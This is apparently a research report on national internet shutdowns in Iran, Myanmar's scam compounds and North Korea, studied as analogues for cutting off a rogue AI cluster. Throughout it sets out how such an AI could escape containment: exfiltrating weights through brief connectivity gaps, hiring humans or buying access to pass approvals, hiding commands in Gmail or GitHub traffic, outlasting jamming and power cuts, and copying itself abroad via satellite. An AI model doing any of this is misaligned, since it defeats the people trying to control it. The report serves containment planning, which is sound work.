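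The change was clear by June 2025, during the twelve-day war with Israel. Traffic fell by about 90 per cent while the routes stayed up, according to Aceto and colleagues. Filters at the gateway gave false answers when people looked up foreign websites and blocked most types of connection. Many Iranians still reached the global internet through VPNs, which send a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad.

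The next shutdown blocked nearly all of those too. On 8 January 2026, as protests over prices grew into demands for a new government, the Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC to cut the country off, according to Filterwatch, a digital rights project that monitors Iran. *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reported that the traffic Cloudflare could see fell by nearly 90 per cent in the half hour from 16:30 UTC and was effectively zero by 18:45.

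The government also cut text messages, landlines, the domestic network and even the special SIM cards that give officials unrestricted access. IODA cites the monitoring group Project Ainita, which thought the shutdown looked rushed because the domestic network and those SIM cards had kept working in 2025. The domestic cut can't have been complete, since Filterwatch also describes a messaging app that ran on Iranian infrastructure and served hundreds of thousands of people during the shutdown. Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, and domestic services soon followed. A government trying to keep a rogue AI away from its own hospitals and factories would want to cut the domestic network as well, but Iran managed this for only about a week.

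Iran's gateway discarded packets in both directions. IODA's network telescope normally receives stray packets from Iran, but their number fell suddenly on 8 January and didn't show a sustained recovery until 24 January. In Egypt in 2011, by contrast, some infected computers kept sending packets abroad after their networks had lost their routes. A rogue cluster in Iran without an exception probably couldn't have sent even one-way messages through the gateway.

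The shutdown had at least one gap, on 9 January, when several universities came back online through IPM from about 11:30 to 15:00 UTC. Sending a full copy of Kimi K3 at 1 Gbps takes about that long. Belson couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the gap.

| Shutdown | Length | Main method | Domestic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Partial route withdrawal and traffic discard | Mostly working |
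| September 2022 | About 100 hours over two weeks | Nightly cuts to mobile networks | Working |
| June 2025 | 2.5 to 4 days at its worst | Filtering at the gateway | Working |
| January 2026 | 10 to 17 days | Traffic discard, with IPv6 routes withdrawn | Down for about a week |
| February to May 2026 | 87 days | Traffic discard with whitelisting | Working, but degraded |

The January shutdown has no single end date because the government restored access in stages. Aceto and colleagues count 10 days, up to the first signs of recovery on 18 January, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 17 days.

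### Measuring a cut that leaves the routes up

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka measured both 2026 shutdowns in three ways. One used BGP records, which showed almost no sign of the shutdowns. Networks abroad had routes to 85.9 per cent of Iran's address blocks on 24 May, during a shutdown of nearly three months, and to 86.1 per cent on 28 May, after the government had ended it.

Their next source was Censys, a company that scans the internet every day and lists the machines that respond. It listed about 935,000 in Iran before the January shutdown and 19,000 on 24 January. During the second shutdown the count fell to between 10,000 and 11,000, about 1 per cent of normal. The lowest daily count was 9,873, on 18 March, but it included machines that had stopped responding, which Censys keeps on its list for up to 72 hours. Only about 3,700 were still responding.

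Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also sent test packets from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks. For 18 days in April, about 97 per cent of the blocks gave no reply. On 26 May the share that could be reached from each of the five cities jumped from about 2 per cent to 10.5 per cent within 18 hours. The levels are a poor measure of how many Iranians were online, because many of the chosen addresses may never have had a machine behind them. The simultaneous jump is much better evidence, and it suggests that somebody changed the settings in one central place.

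The Censys counts can also rise without more machines coming online. After each shutdown, the number of visible machines rose to over 3.3 million, 3.6 times its normal level. About 89 per cent of these machines answered on a channel that devices normally use to find each other on a local network. When Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka queried every address in 20 of the affected blocks, about 93 per cent replied, including most of the addresses that cannot be assigned to a single machine. Every reply was the same 46 bytes. They concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was producing the replies and that most of the extra machines did not exist. The same fake replies explain the rise from 11,000 to 73,000 during April and May, which could be mistaken for a sign that Iran was reconnecting.

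This would complicate any agreement to disconnect a rogue cluster. Foreign inspectors who scanned the site's addresses might get replies when nothing was there. They might also get no reply from a cluster that was online, since a computer can ignore incoming requests and still open outgoing connections. Inspectors would therefore need to see the traffic itself.

### Which networks survived

Some machines stayed visible on at least 12 of 14 days in late March and early April. To find out whether their traffic had to pass through Iran's gateways, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka checked the BGP routes that led to them. The largest groups were:

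| Network | Machines that stayed visible | Routes passing through Iran's gateways |
|---|---:|---:|
| MCCI, a mobile carrier | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran, a hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud, a cloud company | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea, which runs video sites | 779 | 77% |
| SGHL1, a network based abroad | 512 | 0% |
| TCI, a state carrier | 418 | 100% |
| DCI, part of the state backbone | 319 | 100% |
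| TIC, the gateway company | 186 | 100% |

Few of these machines were in people's homes. Most of those behind the gateways belonged to mobile networks, hosting companies and state infrastructure.

The study lists 7,151 such machines, including those on a few smaller networks. Of these, 1,650 (23 per cent) were on networks that outsiders reached almost entirely through foreign carriers. SGHL1 and three other networks had no routes through Iran even before the shutdown. Databases that match addresses to countries place these four in Iran, but their equipment is elsewhere. ArvanCloud is Iranian, but it announces the same addresses from several countries to connect each visitor to a nearby server, so the servers that answered were probably abroad.

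SabaIdea was partly cut off. Five of its 15 address blocks ran through CDN77, a British company that delivers web content from many locations, and these stayed reachable. The other ten ran through TIC and became unreachable.

A foreign company can keep a website online without giving the computers behind it in Iran a way out. HostIran is more worrying for containment because 1,228 of its servers kept answering scanners abroad during the deepest part of the shutdown, even though they were behind TIC's gateway. A rogue AI with access to one of these servers might have had a route out. Nobody has established whether officials deliberately approved the servers, or whether the servers could start connections to any address.

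### Why the second shutdown has two start dates

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the second shutdown to 1 March, when 99.1 per cent of the machines on the Censys list had stopped answering. Other sources date it to 28 February, the day American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began. Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, dates the fall in traffic to 07:06 UTC that day, and Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that connectivity dropped to about 4 per cent of normal.

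In the Censys data, about 231,000 machines stopped answering on 28 February, compared with 55,000 on a typical day that week. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka think this means the government began with a partial cut. But about 89 per cent of the machines on the list two days earlier were fakes. The collapse on 1 March may mostly reflect the gateway no longer producing fake replies, and the real machines may have gone silent the day before. Kentik's traffic data don't have this problem, so 28 February is the better start date for the shutdown, which lasted 87 days.

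### How the exceptions grew

Iran began relaxing the January shutdown by approving individual foreign services. Google Search came back on 18 January while most of the internet stayed blocked. Aceto and colleagues report that later that month the approved list included Gmail, Outlook, ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Filterwatch found that on 12 February traffic was still at 58.9 per cent of its pre-shutdown level.

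The government also approved individual users, giving officials, state media figures and its allies "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. The news agencies Fars and Tasnim kept posting on Telegram and X throughout the January shutdown, and Mohammad Marandi, a professor and government adviser, gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. A channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, came back on 13 January, the day he publicly condemned the protests, though the timing could be a coincidence. Madory reports that in March a government spokesperson openly said access was for people who could "carry the voice of the government further".

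Businesses had to apply for internet access. In a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants had to prove their identity in person, register fixed internet addresses and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. By April, mobile carriers were selling an unfiltered service called "Internet Pro" to a limited group of customers.

Kentik's data show the difference this made. Almost no traffic entered Iran in the first ten days of the January shutdown. Much more entered in the first ten days of the second, and by mid-April traffic was orders of magnitude above January's level and still growing. This is compatible with Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's finding that only about 2 per cent of blocks could be reached throughout the period, because they counted machines that responded to unsolicited requests, whereas Kentik measured data going to anyone, including someone watching a video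 on an approved phone.

Madory argues that the exceptions relieved the pressure to end the shutdown. The dates are consistent with this, since Iran started to relax the January shutdown after ten days but sustained the second one for 87 days. The war may also explain why the second shutdown lasted longer, because it gave the government a better excuse.

### What a favoured site could do

An AI data centre could easily qualify for an exception. Its owner might be a state company or a friend of the government, and it might do work that banks and ministries need. If officials didn't know or didn't believe that a rogue AI was running there, the data centre could stay online while everyone around it was cut off.

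A less favoured AI could cheat the approval process by hiring a merchant to pass the in-person identity check, and the signed pledge would not restrain it. It could also break into an approved machine or buy access from someone who had approval. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes an Iranian who remembered that "every gigabyte of VPN cost a fortune" at the height of the blackouts. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that people with working connections were reselling them.

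Approving services instead of users would leave gaps as well. An AI could instruct its helpers through Gmail and post commands on GitHub for programs abroad to collect. This traffic would be hard to distinguish at the gateway from an office worker's encrypted traffic to the same sites. Google and GitHub could close the accounts but would first have to identify them.

Some features of the Iranian system would help with containment. Fixed addresses make it easier to notice that one merchant is uploading data day and night, and to cut that merchant off. A government worried about an AI rather than protesters could also draw up a much shorter list of exceptions, such as letting a bank exchange payments with a few named computers abroad and nothing else. It would probably struggle to keep the list that short. The communications minister estimates that about 10 million Iranians depend on the digital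 economy, and in April his ministry was negotiating to unblock more addresses for "essential public needs". Each addition to the list would give an AI another account or machine to try.

### Starlink terminals and who used them

Starlink terminals bypass both TIC and IPM. Activists and others have smuggled about 50,000 into Iran since the protests of 2022, according to a press estimate that Aceto and colleagues cite. The American government smuggled in thousands after the January protests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports* (2026). Starlink has no licence in Iran, and Iran has complained to the ITU about it. A recent law treats using Starlink as espionage, punishable by death. Filterwatch reports that terminals still connected thousands of Iranians during the January shutdown, often because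 owners shared them with neighbours.

These figures come from activists, officials and journalists. They are much less certain than the gateway figures, because the usual monitoring tools barely detect satellite connections.

It is also disputed whether Iran's armed forces used Starlink. On 28 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that they had used it to command troops and oversee drone attacks on American forces. The story, summarised in *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026), describes a classified Pentagon report. *Iran Used Elon Musk’s Starlink to Attack US Forces* (Paoletto, 2026) says that two people familiar with SpaceX's internal discussions told the Post the company had reached the same conclusion in March, and that four more sources confirmed the military use.

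SpaceX called The Washington Post's story "patently false" and said it had no evidence of such use, while the Pentagon said it was not aware of the report (The Jerusalem Post, *Musk's SpaceX denies report that Iranian military used Starlink internet*). SpaceX demanded a retraction, but The Washington Post stood by its story (Stanciuc, 2026, *SpaceX demands Washington Post retraction over Iran Starlink report*). The story could well be true, since it has six anonymous sources and SpaceX has a strong commercial reason to deny it, but the classified report isn't public and no one has proved the claim.

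The Post's sources also said that SpaceX responded by requiring identity checks for aircraft that used Starlink at over 100 miles an hour. The checks began within hours of a drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. If the sources are right, SpaceX could pick out attack drones by their speed. It couldn't pick out a rogue cluster that way, because a terminal on a data centre's roof stays still, as one on a house does. SpaceX could disable every terminal in Iran, but that would also cut off the dissidents it had been giving free service.

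### Jamming

Iran began jamming Starlink heavily around 11 January, according to reports collected by Aceto and colleagues. Terminals in some areas lost up to 80 per cent of packets at times, while those elsewhere worked almost normally.

Losing 80 per cent of packets would ruin a video call, but it might not stop an AI. If one packet in five arrives, the sender needs about five attempts for each success, so a 20 Mbps upload carries at most 4 Mbps of useful data, which is enough for everything 2,500 agents write. Ordinary software would do much worse because it usually treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and slows down, but an AI could write a program that keeps resending. Jamming might work better against one known building than against 50,000 scattered terminals, since the state could put its transmitters close by, though a state that knew the building and could get that near could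 probably cut the power.

On 5 October Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the state body that oversees the internet, said on television that in January Iran had disabled Starlink terminals for the first time. He didn't explain how, according to an AFP story in Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). Aghamiri had good reason to present the operation as a success, because his organisation helped coordinate the January shutdown. He may have meant only the jamming. Nothing in the public measurements suggests that Iran can disable terminals across the country.

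### Cutting the electricity instead

A few days earlier, on 30 September, deputy communications minister Mohammad Hafez Hakami had said almost the opposite. He warned that if Starlink became widespread, the government would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead.

Digital Impact Lab thinks he was mainly trying to discourage people from buying terminals. No other official in the material it reviewed repeated the threat. Cutting the electricity would stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and much of the government, while people with batteries or generators could keep their terminals running.

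A large AI cluster would be much harder to keep running through a power cut than a household terminal. Running 10 megawatts of computers on diesel takes roughly 60,000 litres a day, or about two road tankers. A government could stop the tankers, and during a nationwide blackout the data centre's lights and generator noise would make it fairly easy to find.

But the AI could also keep running on much less hardware. One server with eight AI chips could run about 100 agents and draws around 10 kilowatts. A small generator could power it on 60 litres of diesel a day, and a Starlink terminal could carry all the agents' text. A national blackout, which would also cut mains power to hospitals, might therefore stop 99.9 per cent of the cluster and still leave 100 agents online.

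## Scam compounds in Myanmar: cutting off single sites from outside

Around 30 scam compounds line the Myanmar side of the Moei River, which forms part of the border with Thailand. They are the closest known parallel to a rogue cluster in a weakly governed area. They defraud people around the world over ordinary internet connections, local militias protect them, and they long depended on Thailand for electricity and internet access. Thailand and SpaceX have tried to cut them off from outside Myanmar.

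Most of the gangs that run the compounds are Chinese-led. Their workers, many of them held by force, befriend strangers online and talk them into fake investments. Most of this work is typing, which AI agents could also do. A senior Thai police officer thought up to 100,000 people might still work in the compounds, according to *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown* (2025), an investigation by Kua, Walsh and Lepetit-Chella for the news agency AFP.

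According to *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025), the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with Myanmar's military government, protects most of the compounds. The government needs such militias to hold the border against rebels, so it lets them profit from the scams. But it also needs support from China, whose citizens the gangs defraud and traffic. Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described the result as token action "while actually not doing anything" (Arab News, *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*, 2025).

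### Thailand cuts the power, the fuel and the internet

Thailand first cut the compounds' electricity in 2023, when a supply contract expired. Shwe Kokko, one of the largest compounds, had a contract for 8 megawatts and also had five to ten generators of its own, according to BenarNews' *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar*. The Border Guard Force threatened to close the main bridge to Thailand in response.

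The cut didn't last long. Brunwasser's *Final crackdown?* quotes Pinkaew Laungaramsri, a professor at Chiang Mai University, who blamed the gangs' backup power, poor coordination among Thai institutions and resistance from people who profited from the supply, including some Thai officials.

The next attempt went much further. At 9 a.m. on 5 February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity at five border points, 20.37 megawatts in all, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Thailand also cut telecommunications and banned exports of 11 products, including fuel, generators, batteries and solar panels.

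Generators brought Shwe Kokko's lights back on that night, but about 40 per cent of the usual lights stayed off, according to a Bangkok Post story in The Phuket News, *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025). A possible cut had been in the news for days, which gave people time to stock up on fuel and solar panels.

Thailand's power lines fed whole towns, so the cut was not limited to single sites. In Tachileik, far north of Shwe Kokko, it affected about 7,500 households, 45 schools and five hospitals. Officials there turned to Laos for more electricity, but on 7 February Laos announced it would reduce its supply to the town from 30 to 13 megawatts, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025). In Payathonzu, a border town south of the main compounds, the price of diesel rose from 35 to 60 baht a litre. Thai mobile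 phones still worked there after the cut, so the telecommunications ban was incomplete from the start.

Under pressure from China, Thailand and Myanmar, the militias released about 7,000 workers that month. The compounds soon started to grow again.

### Starlink replaces the Thai connection

By 18 February, 13 days after the cut, KK Park, another large compound, had more than 1,000 Starlink dishes on its roofs, as Ruser reported in *The Monthly Roundup*. Thai intelligence put the number above 2,000 by May. Some dishes predated the cut. In The Nation Thailand's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025), a charity worker in Thailand said the dishes had first appeared in 2023, after an earlier, short-lived Thai attempt to disrupt the gangs' phones and internet. That attempt may have done more harm than good, because it gave the gangs a reason to arrange a backup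 before the more serious cut in February.

International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, found 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The figure comes from mobile phone data, so it is not a count of dishes. Nationally, Starlink had too little traffic before February to appear on APNIC's list of internet providers in Myanmar. It entered the list at number 56 in late April and was the largest provider every day from 3 July to 1 October.

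AFP's investigation, published on 14 October, found nearly 80 dishes on one roof in KK Park. It also found new office and dormitory blocks at many compounds and at least five new ferry crossings to supply them from Thailand. According to Kinetz, the research group C4ADS found that 14 of the 21 compounds it examined had built or expanded since January. Thailand's cuts probably disrupted the gangs for a few weeks, but eight months later their compounds were larger than before.

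### SpaceX disables 2,500 terminals

Californian prosecutors warned Starlink in July 2024 that scammers were using its service, but received no response. In July 2025, US Senator Maggie Hassan also asked the company to act. On 21 October, the day after Myanmar's military announced a raid on KK Park, SpaceX said it had disabled over 2,500 Starlink kits "in the vicinity of" suspected scam centres. The soldiers had seized only 30 terminals, according to the BBC's *SpaceX says it has cut Starlink services to Myanmar scam camps*.

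SpaceX didn't say when it disabled the terminals, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*. APNIC's estimates suggest it may have started weeks earlier. Up to 14 per cent of Myanmar's internet users connected through Starlink that summer, but the share began to fall at the end of September and was below 7 per cent by 10 November, Malay Mail's *Scam crackdown slashes Starlink connections in Myanmar* (2025) reports.

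At least two compounds were still using Starlink in December. A worker at one of them, Hengsheng Park 4, told Kinetz that three of his company's terminals had stopped working but a fourth still worked. Losing three of four connections is a serious problem for a scam company, but it might hardly hinder an AI, because one terminal can carry the text of thousands of agents.

The raid emptied KK Park but did little damage to the gangs. The government said it had demolished 413 buildings by 13 December. The Centre for Information Resilience, a London non-profit, analysed the first wave of demolition and found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged. One company moved dozens of workers, their computers and its Wi-Fi equipment to a nearby compound to restart a gold investment scam aimed at older American men. Other workers reportedly left for Cambodia, Mauritius and mainland Africa.

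A rebel group, the Karen National Union, stormed another compound, Shunda Park, on 21 November. The group gave Thai investigators 604 phones, bank cards, computers and other items of evidence. Jason Tower, an expert on organised crime, thought this looked "much more like a real crackdown". The rebels had no stake in the compound, which stood in territory held by a militia on the government's side. Outsiders trying to stop a rogue cluster in such an area might find the host's local enemies more useful than the government.

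### Back to cables in 2026

On 2 July 2026 SpaceX began restricting Starlink terminals that users had kept outside their country of registration for too long. Service providers estimated that over 20 per cent of the terminals in Myanmar went offline, according to DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* (2026). On 17 August SpaceX also ended Global Roam, a plan that many people in Myanmar used.

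By then, compounds south of the town of Myawaddy had switched to fibre. Local sources in Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* described cables running from Myawaddy through a conflict zone to Mount Mulayit, where gangs had moved. One resident said a Starlink connection there could "barely support two phones". If that means about 1 Mbps, the connection could still carry the text output of 625 AI agents at once.

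Thai authorities have kept looking for lines across the border. In March 2026 the carrier True noticed unusual traffic near Mae Sot, and police cut an illegal link to a scam centre (Chiang Rai Times, *Cyber Police Cut Illegal Internet Transmission to Scam Center*, 2026). In October they found a high-speed line running from Kanchanaburi province to a compound in Myanmar (Tomas, *Internet Cable Found Running to Myanmar Scam Compound*, 2026). A carrier can therefore sometimes detect a hidden customer from traffic volume alone, though an AI cluster that sent mostly text would be harder to spot.

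The table shows how soon after each cut someone saw a compound or its staff operating again. The actual gaps may have been shorter, because operations resumed before anyone reported them.

| Cut | Evidence of recovery | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Thai electricity, 5 February 2025 | Lights on at Shwe Kokko | Same day |
| Thai internet, 5 February 2025 | Over 1,000 dishes at KK Park | 13 days |
| Raid on KK Park, 20 October 2025 | Workers restarting scams elsewhere | Under 2 months |
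| SpaceX's disabling, announced 21 October 2025 | Two compounds still on Starlink | None at those two |
| SpaceX's roaming limits, 2 July 2026 | Fibre at Mount Mulayit | About 6 weeks |

The gangs kept moving in November 2026. Some left Shwe Kokko for Payathonzu, according to DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026), and others moved to major cities. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026) reports that soldiers raided three compounds in Myawaddy on 27 November and detained over 150 people, and that Thai forces arrested another 41 who had crossed the river.

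The compounds never lost all their connections at once. When Thailand cut their power and internet in February 2025, the gangs still had satellite links, and when SpaceX restricted those, they found cables again. If SpaceX had disabled the terminals on the same morning as the Thai cut, the compounds would have had generators but very little internet access. Anyone planning to isolate a rogue cluster would want its power, cable and satellite providers to cut it off within the same hour.

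### Disabling a terminal by identity or by area

A satellite operator can choose which terminals to disable in two ways.

One way is to block terminals by identity. Each Starlink terminal has its own identifier and belongs to an account, so SpaceX can refuse to serve the ones on a list. In November 2025 American prosecutors sought warrants to seize terminals at a scam centre, according to the US Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* explains that the warrants required SpaceX to disable specific devices. This leaves nearby users connected, but somebody has to find out which terminals belong to the gang, and the gang can replace them. Gangs south of Myawaddy paid 100,000 to 300,000 baht (roughly $2,800 to $8,400) for a terminal on the black market. That is up to ten times the normal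 price, but a business with a worldwide income can easily afford it.

The operator can instead cut off service by area, which is known as geofencing. The network needs a terminal's approximate location to serve it, so the operator can refuse service to any terminal inside a boundary. This blocks new terminals too, but it also cuts off everyone else in the area. Burma News International's *Fact-Check* reported that in October 2025 Starlink went down along the border between Thailand and Karen State but stayed up on Myanmar's other borders. Some internet cafes with no links to the scams went offline, while parts of Myawaddy Township kept their service.

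That pattern suggests SpaceX selected terminals by area. But a strict boundary around Hengsheng Park 4 would have stopped all four of the company's terminals. SpaceX may have listed the terminals it saw near each compound and then disabled those, which would have missed any that were switched off or arrived later.

The July 2026 limits were cruder than either method. A terminal now stops working after 30 days outside its registered country, according to DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026). Starlink has no licence in Myanmar, so people there register their terminals abroad, and the rule applies to a village clinic as much as to a scam compound. The compound is more likely to get round it, for example by buying a more expensive plan. Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy* reports that local insiders expected the gangs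 to have done this already.

SpaceX could combine the methods by blocking an area and exempting approved terminals. Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026), translated from The Economist, reports that aid workers have heard rumours that the US State Department keeps a list of approved terminals, but none seems to know how to get on it. Starlink has also begun asking users to verify their identity, which an official in one rebel-held state says is impossible for civilians in conflict zones. As with Iran's exceptions, a well-funded gang or AI might produce the right papers more easily than an honest user.

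Geofencing should work better against an AI data centre than against a scam gang, because the data centre is hard to move. If outsiders knew which building housed the cluster, a boundary a few hundred metres wide might block the satellite dishes on its roof. But the cluster could put a dish in a village several kilometres away and run a fibre to it. The satellite operator would then have to widen the boundary and disconnect more people, without knowing when it had gone far enough.

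### Who else lost their connection

Myanmar's government has cut phone and internet service in over 40 per cent of the country's townships, according to Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026). People in many of these places rely on Starlink for hospitals, schools and warnings of air raids.

On 1 September 2026 an aircraft bombed a tungsten mine at Maw Chi, killing five people and injuring six. Observers near an airfield normally warned the miners when a plane took off, but one of the Starlink terminals in the warning system had been cut off, according to a local rebel commander. On 7 November the military bombed a school and nearby homes in Kani Township, killing 11 people, four of them children. Resistance forces had learned of the attack in advance, but a resident said the warning didn't arrive in time because the village had no Starlink connection. About a month earlier,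 a warning had reached another village in time to clear the area, and nobody was hurt.

These accounts come from people on one side of a civil war, and the military dropped the bombs. But several witnesses describe the same kind of failure, and it is hard to see how a village could get a warning within minutes without phone service.

Over 250 civil society groups say that disconnecting Starlink terminals endangers 13 million people, nearly a quarter of Myanmar's population. At Starlink's peak in 2025, 14 per cent of internet users connected through it, which would be under 8 million people even if everyone in the country were online. The groups' figure probably includes many people who depend on someone else's connection, and use may have grown since the 2025 peak.

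In July, the groups asked SpaceX to target the scammers and spare everyone else, according to Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*. On 18 November, over 120 more terminals went offline in Arakan (Rakhine) State, on the opposite side of the country from the compounds. SpaceX has not explained this publicly, though it told some aid workers that it was trying to cut off scam centres under pressure from Washington.

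An outside company trying to isolate a rogue cluster would face the same choice between missing some of the cluster's terminals and disconnecting people who need theirs. The company might accept far more harm to bystanders if it believed the AI threatened millions of lives. It would also have less time to work out which terminals the cluster was using.

### Whether fraud fell

Nobody seems to have measured whether the cuts reduced fraud. In July 2025, five months after Thailand's cuts, the Thai police general in charge of fighting cybercrime said he had no precise figures on whether fraudulent calls to other countries had fallen.

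The best loss figures are from before the cuts. Thais lost an average of 80 million baht a day (over $2 million) to call-centre scams from March 2022 to June 2024. The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost $10 billion to Southeast Asian scam operations in 2024, 66 per cent more than the year before. The FBI's figure for 2024 is higher, at over $16 billion, probably because it includes fraud from elsewhere. A newer total would still be hard to interpret, because victims rarely know which country a message came from, and a gang that moves from Myanmar to Cambodia may keep robbing the same people.

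Other evidence is indirect. The compounds grew between February and October 2025, so Thailand's cuts probably didn't reduce their income for long. Starlink's share fell that autumn, which shows that many people lost a connection, but some were civilians and some gangs may have found another provider. SpaceX's cut also came within weeks of the raid on KK Park, so even good monthly figures on losses couldn't easily separate the effects of the two. Fulcrum says the scam centres "grew exponentially" in 2025 and 2026 but gives no numbers. The American government had restrained over $1 billion in cryptocurrency by 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force*, but that figure measures how much it recovered rather than how much the gangs stole.

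The most useful data would probably be monthly payments into cryptocurrency accounts traced to particular compounds. If payments to KK Park's accounts had stopped on 5 February and resumed two weeks later, that would show how much the internet cut had cost the gangs. The same approach might help with a rogue AI that earned money, if investigators could identify its accounts.

### A compound and a data centre

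If the Thai police officer's upper estimate is right, a cluster of 100,000 agents would have about as many workers as all the compounds combined. It would draw roughly 10 megawatts at a single site, which is more than Shwe Kokko's contract and about half of what Thailand supplied at all five points. Each agent would use about 100 watts, compared with around 10 for a scammer with a phone, who can also keep working through a power cut until the battery runs out.

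The cluster would burn 60,000 litres of diesel a day. At the price in Payathonzu after the ban, that would cost 3.6 million baht, or about $100,000, over four times what Thailand had charged for the same amount of electricity. Solar panels wouldn't help much. They produce perhaps a sixth of their rated power, averaged over day and night, so the cluster would need about 60 hectares of them, plus batteries.

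But the compounds also show that a protected site can get a lot of fuel past a ban. If Shwe Kokko was drawing its full 8 megawatts and replaced half of that with generators, the generators would have burned about 24,000 litres of fuel a day. Thai police admitted that fuel smuggling was undermining their measures. A militia that could bring in that much for a scam compound might bring in two and a half times as much for an AI that paid more.

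Moving would be harder for the cluster than for the gangs. A scam company can reopen in any building with phones and an internet connection, and Ruser describes small operations that need only an office, workers, guards and Starlink. The cluster's 1,000 servers would fit on lorries, but they couldn't run until somebody had prepared another building with 10 megawatts of power and enough cooling. A raid that destroyed the servers would remove nearly everything the AI needed to run at that site. The raid on KK Park did much less damage to the gangs, whose workers jumped the fence and found new employers.

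The AI could split up, as some gangs have, and run on single servers in ordinary buildings, but it would have to get the hardware out before a raid.

It would be easier for the AI to copy itself abroad. A scam company that moves to Cambodia has to transport its workers by car or plane, and its old site loses them, whereas an AI can send a copy and keep the original running. Nearly 80 dishes, the number on that one roof in KK Park, could together upload about 1.6 Gbps if each managed 20 Mbps. Uploading a full copy of Kimi K3 would then take a little over two hours, or longer if so many dishes in one place slowed each other down. By comparison, SpaceX took 15 months to announce any action after the Californian prosecutors' warning.

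## North Korea: operating worldwide from behind a few links

North Korea reaches the internet through one carrier at home and two abroad, yet the FBI blames it for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Many of the people and machines behind North Korea's hacking are in other countries, so the theft is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI could do as much damage over a limited connection.

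### One carrier and 1,024 addresses

Star Joint Venture, North Korea's only internet provider, announces four blocks of 256 addresses, or 1,024 in total. CAIDA, a research group that maps the internet, counts two upstream carriers and no customer networks for the provider. IPinfo's *AS number details* lists the same number of addresses, no IPv6 addresses and 67 website domains. Afghanistan still had twice as many addresses visible from abroad on the night the Taliban shut down its internet.

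The two upstream carriers are almost certainly China Unicom and Russia's TransTeleCom, both state-controlled. China Unicom carried nearly all of Star's traffic until a route through TransTeleCom appeared on 1 October 2017, according to CircleID (2017). Analysts thought the new link soon carried about 60 per cent of the country's traffic. TransTeleCom confirmed only that its network was connected to North Korea's under a 2009 agreement, according to Business Insider's *A state-sponsored Russian company is providing internet for North Korea*. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found that only one of the four blocks used the Russian route.

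The public counts probably miss some connections. Recorded Future also found North Koreans using a block of addresses from a Russian satellite company. BGP records don't show how many physical cables lie behind a route or how much data they can carry, as APNIC's *The Internet in North Korea* (2015) acknowledges.

Most North Koreans have never used the internet. Some universities and organisations in Pyongyang have access under heavy monitoring, according to 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026). Everyone else has only a national intranet, available by phone or computer, and mobile phones can't call abroad. North Korea therefore whitelists internet access permanently, while Iran has done so only during shutdowns. A rogue cluster in North Korea would need access to one of the few approved connections.

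### Outages and their causes

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | The whole country went offline for about nine and a half hours | Unproven, possibly American retaliation |
| January 2022 | Repeated outages on several days | One private American |
| March 2025 | Many foreign carriers rejected all four routes | A faulty security record |
| June 2025 | All routes failed for several hours | Probably internal |
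| October 2026 | Websites failed on and off for 32 hours | Probably a flood of hostile traffic |

The 2014 outage came a month after hackers attacked Sony Pictures over a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. The American government blamed North Korea for the attack, according to CISA's *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*. President Obama had promised a proportional response three days before the outage. Michael McCaul, a senior congressman, later said the outage was retaliation, but the government never confirmed it.

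Alejandro Caceres, an American security researcher, took down North Korea's internet in 2022, a year after North Korean hackers had targeted him. Many observers had suspected a foreign state, partly because North Korea was testing missiles at the time. *Why a private US citizen decided to take down North Korea's internet* (Reddy, 2024) reports that he acted alone and later struggled to convince the American government that he had been right.

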